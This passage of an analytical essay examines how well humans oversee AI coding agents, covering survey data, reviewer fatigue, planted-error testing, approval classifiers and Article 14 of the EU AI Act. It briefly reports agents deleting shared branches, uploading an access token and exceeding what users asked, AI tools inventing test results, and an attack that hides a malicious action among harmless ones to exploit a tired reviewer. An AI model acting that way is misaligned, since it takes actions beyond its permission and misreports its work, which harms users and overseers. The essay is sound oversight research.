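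The amount of correction also varies. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which nearly half of Claude Code's pull requests needed human revision before merging. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covered several agents, found that reviewers had visibly requested or made changes in only 15.4 per cent of merged pull requests. It also found that projects merged work from Codex and Cursor without discussion more often than they did work from some other agents. Averages across agents can therefore change when one agent becomes more popular, even if reviewers work the same way as before.

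A merged change may still contain errors. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's later quality. To measure checking directly, researchers would need to trace errors found later back to the people who reviewed the code and count how many they missed.

### Careful about code, less careful about actions

Surveys can cover checking that leaves no public record. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67 per cent said so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

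The 61 per cent includes anyone who often approved even one of seven kinds of action this way, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. For individual kinds, the share of all respondents who did so ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet and connected tools. Some of those approvals were probably sensible, but it is not reassuring that a fifth of developers often let an agent read sensitive files without a close look.

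Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were also less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without close review. Inspecting diffs may make developers more careful, or developers who are already careful may do both.

Developers who knew about agents' failures did not approve actions more carefully, so such knowledge is evidently not enough to keep people vigilant. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The result doesn't mean that awareness makes people careless, because people who approve freely may run into more problems.

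The developers' trust in agents also seemed to depend more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation in how much independence they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained 2 per cent. If trust were well calibrated, we might expect the activity to matter more. However, most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from different developers trusting agents with different activities.

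Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem in *From Preventive to Reactive*, for which they interviewed 15 software engineers and watched them work. The engineers trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally. None included security requirements in their first prompt, not even those who had just discussed the relevant risks in the interview. They mostly thought about security during review, when time pressure competed for their attention.

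The sample of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also has problems. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, discarding 251 mainly because they were completed in under 13 minutes. This was sensible, since people can now easily use AI to fill in surveys for a small payment, but it may have excluded some genuine developers who were in a hurry, who are also the people most likely to approve actions quickly. The main results were similar for people recruited through social media and referrals and those recruited through a survey platform.

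Outside software, the evidence on checking is thinner. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, workers kept about two-thirds of AI outputs with minor edits at most. They might have checked those outputs carefully and found little to change, or barely looked at them. Epoch AI also found no consistent relationship between how much people edited and how much time they said they saved.

### Supervision as tiring work

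The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey had many reasons to check less that were unrelated to unpredictable rewards. Although 83 per cent said agents had reduced their workload, 63 per cent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely mentally demanding. The most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written. One respondent said that moving from writing to reviewing "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

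Half of the developers admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers were more likely to say this if they found it more demanding to monitor agents during other work or to handle approval requests and interruptions. The correlations were 0.24 and 0.22, so these demands account for little of the difference between people. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who accepts code without understanding it may later find the agent harder to supervise.

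The survey measured how demanding the work felt, not whether people checked less as they grew tired. Researchers could test this by comparing how many errors the same reviewers catch early and late in the day in equally difficult code.

The amount of code is another problem. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produced, and 51 per cent had trouble spotting problems in plausible-looking code. A perfectly reliable assistant would produce just as much code, although reviewers would have less need to read it.

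Frequent errors seem to make developers value their agents less. Respondents who more often received plausible but wrong output were less likely to think their agents were worth the cost, with a correlation of −0.26. The same was true for 10 of the other 11 problems in the survey. We might expect the opposite if intermittent failure made agents more attractive, though developers could still use an agent compulsively while having a low opinion of it.

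### Better models, new users and chosen settings

The agents improved over the period these records cover, so it is hard to tell whether people became complacent. Even a clear decline in checking could be a sensible response to rarer errors, provided the remaining errors are no more serious.

The mix of users also changed. In a large developer survey that Wu and colleagues cite, 31 per cent of developers used AI agents in 2025. A smaller follow-up in April 2026 found that 59 per cent did. New users can change average behaviour even when no individual behaves differently. For example, Claude Code's very longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, then became somewhat shorter. Its user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suggests that the new users may partly explain the shorter turns, along with people returning from holiday to more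 limited work projects.

People also choose their own settings. Anthropic reports that users of its automatic approval mode submit about 25 per cent more pull requests than others on its business plans, but productive developers may simply be more likely to choose that mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live system, occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in automatic mode. Manual approval didn't prevent all harm, but people may choose it for riskier work, so those sessions could go wrong more often even if users read every request.

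Continued use is the easiest behaviour to see in the records. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which could reflect compulsion, usefulness or an employer's instructions. To test the slot-machine claim, a company would have to compare users with similar tasks and the same average success rate, and check whether those whose successes came more irregularly send more prompts after a run of failures. None of these studies reports that comparison.

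A company could study checking in the same way by following individual users from their first session and recording their settings, the tests they run and the errors found later. It would also need to follow people who stop using the agent. Otherwise, developers who left because they caught too many mistakes would disappear from the data, and the remaining users would look more trusting each month.

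## Ways to keep human oversight effective

Airport baggage screeners have much the same problem as people who review an AI assistant's work, because nearly every bag they see is harmless. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the system also gives screeners regular feedback on their performance, which real threats are too rare to provide.

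Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest doing the same with AI agents. A company would plant known errors in an agent's output, and an overseer who missed them would get a break, different work or more training. This addresses the low-prevalence effect by making errors more common without making the agent worse. If Holland was right that finding a signal rewards looking, the planted errors should also keep overseers in the habit of checking.

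In the best recent test, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 per cent of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all had a T, and circled it after each answer, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection rose from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent. It rose about as much when students got no feedback on the extra displays, so they probably improved mainly because they came to expect more targets.

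That gain is useful, particularly since simpler remedies have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several of these, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

But when students searched for both Ts and Os, and all the extra targets were of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that they looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often. Similarly, a developer who keeps finding planted date errors may get better at checking dates but no better at noticing missing refunds. The experiments also used far more planted targets than a workplace would tolerate. In those with two kinds of target, one display in four contained an extra target. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes an airport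 that added a threat to only 2.9 per cent of bags.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projected threats, shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners who detected more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. The projected threats were easier to detect than the real items, so a screener who detects 90 per cent of projected threats won't necessarily catch 90 per cent of real ones. The study shows that projected threats can measure vigilance, but it does not show that they improve it. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at airports without it, though the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways.

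Scoring an individual reviewer fairly takes many tests. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 projected threats per screener for even a rough comparison between individuals. If 2.9 per cent of bags contain a projected threat, each screener must check about 3,400 bags (100 ÷ 0.029). At the same rate, a developer who reviewed 20 changes a day would need more than eight months of working days to see 100 planted errors, so planted errors are better suited to assessing a team than a person.

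Researchers have planted errors in AI-written code and text, but mostly in one-off studies, such as the one with Dissanayake's billing function. In Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, 903 office workers reviewed a business proposal with two deliberate flaws. One was that the proposal measured success by website traffic, although its aim was to reduce requests for IT support. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, recommends labelling early drafts so that polished writing does not hide such problems. There seems to be no published trial of whether regularly planting errors in AI-written work helps people find the real ones.

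Good test errors are also hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes inserting 100 errors into psychology papers to grade AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found them easily, and making subtler ones required deleting important information as well as adding mistakes. A similar test in code might delete the line that subtracts refunds. Software would then have to restore the line before release, even if the reviewer missed the deletion, so that the test didn't cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues add that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the scores for other purposes.

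### Returning work to people

Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a different remedy in 1996, using the same kind of flight simulation as the earlier gauge experiments. Participants steered and managed fuel for three half-hour sessions while automation handled the gauges. In the middle of the second session, some took over the gauges for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Others did so only if they had been monitoring poorly. A comparison group used the automation throughout.

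All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups eligible for it detected significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was no less reliable. The manual work seems to improve attention, and it may also have reminded people what a fault looked like.

Mitchell and colleagues give another reason for people who use AI assistants to work unaided regularly. Someone who never writes billing code may eventually be unable to tell whether an agent's version is right. Manual work could address both problems, but it is a greater burden in programming than it was in the simulator, because some programming tasks take many times longer by hand. A team might do better to choose small tasks that exercise the knowledge needed for review, such as calculating a few members' balances by hand. The 1996 experiment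 can't show how often this would be necessary, or whether ten minutes would help with something as complicated as code.

### Making silent failures visible

Neither remedy helps much if the overseer cannot recognise the error. The gym's accountant could supply five sample accounts with known balances, including one with a refund, and nobody could release the billing function until it reproduced those balances. A failed test would reveal the error even if the developer was tired.

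Tests of an agent's work have to come from the requirement, because an agent that writes its own tests could repeat its misunderstanding in them. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) describes a worse problem, in which AI tools invented test results, and recommends checking their work against standards that people have verified.

In Dissanayake's experiment, participants fixed most of the silent defects that their checks exposed and very few of the others. Better programmers probably chose better checks, so seeing the checks' results does not explain the whole difference. Participants also left some exposed defects unfixed, so a visible failure still needs someone who understands it. Tests also find only the kinds of mistake that their writers thought of.

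An assistant could also mark the parts of its work that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 functions are faulty, and software marks 100 functions as doubtful, including 16 of the faulty ones. A developer who reads only those 100 now finds a fault in about one function in six, which should make close reading feel more worthwhile. If the developer catches 90 per cent of the marked faults, the number that escape is:

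16 × 0.1 + 4 = 5.6

The careless developer in the earlier example, who read everything but missed 40 per cent of the faults, let 8 through. If the software had marked only 10 of the faulty functions, 11 faults would escape, made up of 1 of the marked faults and all 10 unmarked ones. The marks save time either way, but they improve safety only if they cover most of the faults, and an assistant could easily be confident about an error like the billing one and leave it unmarked.

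### Asking less often

Some systems ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when software decides which of an agent's actions to send to a person. If it sends too few, it allows dangerous actions by itself. If it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves them. Turan gives the reviewer's reliability as:

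r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has seen, and C is the number they can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20 per cent at the 65th.

For example, suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through whatever the reviewer sees. The software is fairly good at ranking actions by risk:

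| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions the software allows | Dangerous actions the reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Sending the reviewer all 100 actions is almost as bad as sending only ten, but this depends on how well the software ranks the actions. If it chose 40 at random, it would allow six dangerous ones without review, and the reviewer, growing tired, would approve about 0.2 more on average. That is worse than sending all 100.

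Turan ran the model on 125 actions that an AI had scored for risk, chosen to include many hard cases. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 per cent when every action was sent. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88 per cent of routine actions for approval, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40 per cent chance of success. When it sent 26 per cent, the reviewer stayed alert until there were about 100 harmless actions.

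Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and that no people took part. In the model, the reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, so even fresh reviewers may be unreliable, and preventing fatigue may help little. People also disagree about what is dangerous. When three AI models played reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the most relaxed judged 87 of the 125 actions safe and the most cautious judged 45 safe. A company that wants to ask its staff for approval less often has to decide first which actions are dangerous, and it needs a study of real reviewers to find out how many requests they can handle.

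### Reviewing plans and consequential actions

A company could make fewer approval requests by asking people to review more than one command at a time. The gym developer might approve a plan for the whole billing change, let the agent edit files and run tests, and then review all the results together. The agent would still have to stop before sending bills or deleting records. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both reviewing related actions together and limiting in advance what an agent may do alone.

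Reviewing a plan need not take longer than approving each action. Reading 40 approval requests for five seconds each takes 200 seconds, which is enough time to read a short plan properly. A plan can also show how actions fit together. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a password, writes it to a file and publishes the file, where each step might look harmless on its own.

However, a plan shows only what the agent intends to do. A careful reader could notice if the billing plan left out refunds. But if the plan mentioned refunds and the code handled them wrongly, reading the plan would not reveal the error and might even reassure the reader. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do. Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual actions, which suggests that they engage with plans. To show whether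 people catch more errors by reviewing plans or individual actions, an experiment would have to plant the same errors under both arrangements.

### Giving routine approvals to software

Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did. According to Anthropic, a fast filter first blocks anything suspicious, including 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and a slower stage then reconsiders what the filter blocked. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask the user.

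The classifier does less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, such as by deleting something it thought was in the way, and the classifier allowed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. The sample includes only actions that someone refused or later flagged, so it leaves out any that everyone missed. Anthropic says that the classifier should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

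AI tools also review finished code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found tens of thousands of cases in which one company's AI reviewed code written by another's, but did not measure whether the reviews were correct. Using different models may help, since *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that the errors different models detected overlapped surprisingly little.

The main objection is that people who stop reviewing will gradually stop understanding the work. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. Agarwal and colleagues note that, besides finding defects, reviews teach newcomers how a project works and keep the team aware of what others are changing. Some of these benefits may already be disappearing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate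 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, human reviewers in AI research projects on GitHub were making 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had made on code in early 2024. For other code the figure was 46 per cent, so AI authorship does not explain most of the decline.

The reply to this objection is that people learn little about billing from repeatedly approving package installations. They learn by thinking about designs, reading important code and explaining it to colleagues, and automated approval could give them more time for this. This argument is convincing for routine permissions but much less so for reviews of finished code. It also assumes that people will spend the saved time on understanding the system. The objection still holds if a company instead gives each developer more agents to supervise.

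### Making mistakes reversible

These remedies all try to prevent or catch mistakes, but it is often easier to make sure mistakes can be undone. A developer can keep every version of the code, let the agent work on a copy of the data, and store backups where the agent cannot reach them.

In the earlier example, a destructive command cost the gym developer a day's work, so it was worth spending five seconds on each request if more than one in 2,900 was destructive. Suppose a backup cuts the loss to the ten minutes needed to restore it. With the same 50 per cent chance of recognising the danger, reading breaks even at:

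5 ÷ (0.5 × 600) = 0.017

The developer can now reasonably skip reviewing the requests unless more than about one in 60 is destructive. Anthropic applies similar reasoning in its automatic mode, where the agent can edit files within the project without going through the classifier because the developer can review those edits later in the version history.

Some actions cannot be undone. Anthropic's log of incidents includes an agent that deleted branches (separate lines of development) from a shared code store and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Someone with a copy could restore the branches. The engineer could cancel the token, but could not be certain that nobody had already used it. The gym can correct its billing code in a minute, but it may still have to apologise to members it overcharged. Reversibility also depends on someone noticing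 the error in time, so it protects much better against a deleted folder than against a small error that goes into every monthly bill for a year.

### Why an erratic assistant is a poor remedy

Making assistants less dependable is a doubtful way to keep overseers alert, even though people in the 1993 experiment monitored automation better when its reliability kept changing. When about half of the AI-written assertions were wrong, programmers still did no better than guessing at recognising the bad ones. An article in Medical Economics (2026) about AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations, does say that a scribe that was wrong half the time "would keep you sharp", but it says this to explain why good scribes are risky, not to recommend bad ones.

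Unreliable automation can let more faults through than reliable automation, even when its unreliability keeps people alert. Alternating automation failed on about 28 per cent of faults, and participants caught 82 per cent of those failures, so about 5 faults in every 100 got past both the computer and the person (28 × 0.18). Automation that dealt with 98 per cent of faults would let only 2 in 100 through, even if the person caught none.

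Deliberate errors would also waste time and lead people to reject good work, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have done more often with the worse AI. Silent errors might not improve attention at all, and the alertness that followed a visible failure in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment may have lasted only one task. Planted errors are a better way to get whatever benefit unpredictability offers, because the company knows where they are and can remove them.

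### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its context of use and how independently it acts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

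The article mentions automation bias by name and requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the system automatically or too much. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

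Most coding and writing assistants fall outside these rules because the Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by what people use them for. The listed uses include hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act also covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 14 would normally apply if the gym used AI to rank job applicants, but it would not apply to the agent that wrote the billing function.

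The duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 requires that overseers have the right abilities but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. A provider could warn users about automation bias in a manual and do little else to counter it. In Wu's survey, developers who knew about agents' security problems approved actions no more carefully than other developers, so awareness alone is a weak safeguard.

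### Reviewers in name only

Critics of human oversight argue that a reviewer who cannot realistically catch errors is worse than no reviewer, because everyone else believes the system is safe. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. The company can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

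*Regulating the drafting fiction* examined official guidance on AI scribes and found that the documents agree most clearly on one safeguard, that the clinician must verify the note. One tells clinicians to confirm that it is "true, accurate, and complete". But automation bias weakens this check, and a clinician reading a fluent note at the end of the day may not remember every detail of the conversation. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" for AI output and points out that clinicians often have little insight into how the AI reached its conclusion.

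Human reviewers are worth keeping because even a poor one catches something. Anthropic's testers refused six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI note-taking tools help in medical settings only when professionals review the notes. A reviewer can also notice that the task itself was a bad idea, which no test of the code would reveal. Human review was far from perfect before AI, but few people would take that as a reason to stop reviewing code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, in which 54 per cent of code reviews missed bugs in the changes they approved.

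Much depends on whether other people relax because there is a reviewer. Suppose a developer catches 60 per cent of errors alone, and a nominal reviewer catches 10 per cent of whatever is left. Together they catch:

1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 64 per cent

If the developer takes less care because someone else will check the work, and catches only 50 per cent of errors, the total falls to 55 per cent with a reviewer who catches 10 per cent of the rest (1 − 0.5 × 0.9). Adding this reviewer does more harm than good once the developer's own rate drops below about 56 per cent. A reviewer who caught half of the remaining errors would be valuable even if the developer became much less careful.

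Organisations can therefore keep the reviewer but stop treating the role alone as enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the output, making sure they do not benefit from approving it, and removing targets that reward them for speed. If a company cannot meet these conditions, it would be more honest to treat the AI's output as unreviewed and restrict what the AI may do.

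### Measuring errors found

A company cannot tell whether a reviewer is good from approval records, the number of comments, or the time the reviewer has a file open. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. This could be a useful warning, but it could also mean that the agent has improved. Employees who know that the company measures their reading time can also leave a file open without reading it.

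Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The most direct way to approximate this is to report the share of planted errors that reviewers find and the share of correct work that they wrongly reject. Reports should separate the results by kind of error, so that finding 19 misspelled names does not hide one missed refund error. They should also include a margin of uncertainty, because a team that finds 15 of 20 planted errors (75 per cent) could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere between 53 and 89 per cent.

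Companies can estimate how many errors work really contains by checking a random sample much more closely than usual. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a project in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for invented content, omissions, other wrongly included material and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could have done if left uncorrected. These evaluations are much more informative than the share of text that physicians edited, although physicians could record only the errors they noticed.

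Two independent reviewers can give some idea of what both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a sample, the other finds 10, and 6 of the errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, which suggests that the second finds about half of all errors. The estimated total is therefore:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method underestimates the total if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if they rely on the same tests.

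Errors found after release are the most realistic measure, but the counts can mislead. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They were busier in general, and the study found no significant increase in bug fixes beyond that, so the extra fixes are not clear evidence of careless review. The study also could not tell which fixes repaired which changes. A company with access to its own code could trace each bug to the change that introduced it, then record who reviewed that change, how serious the bug was and how long it went unnoticed.
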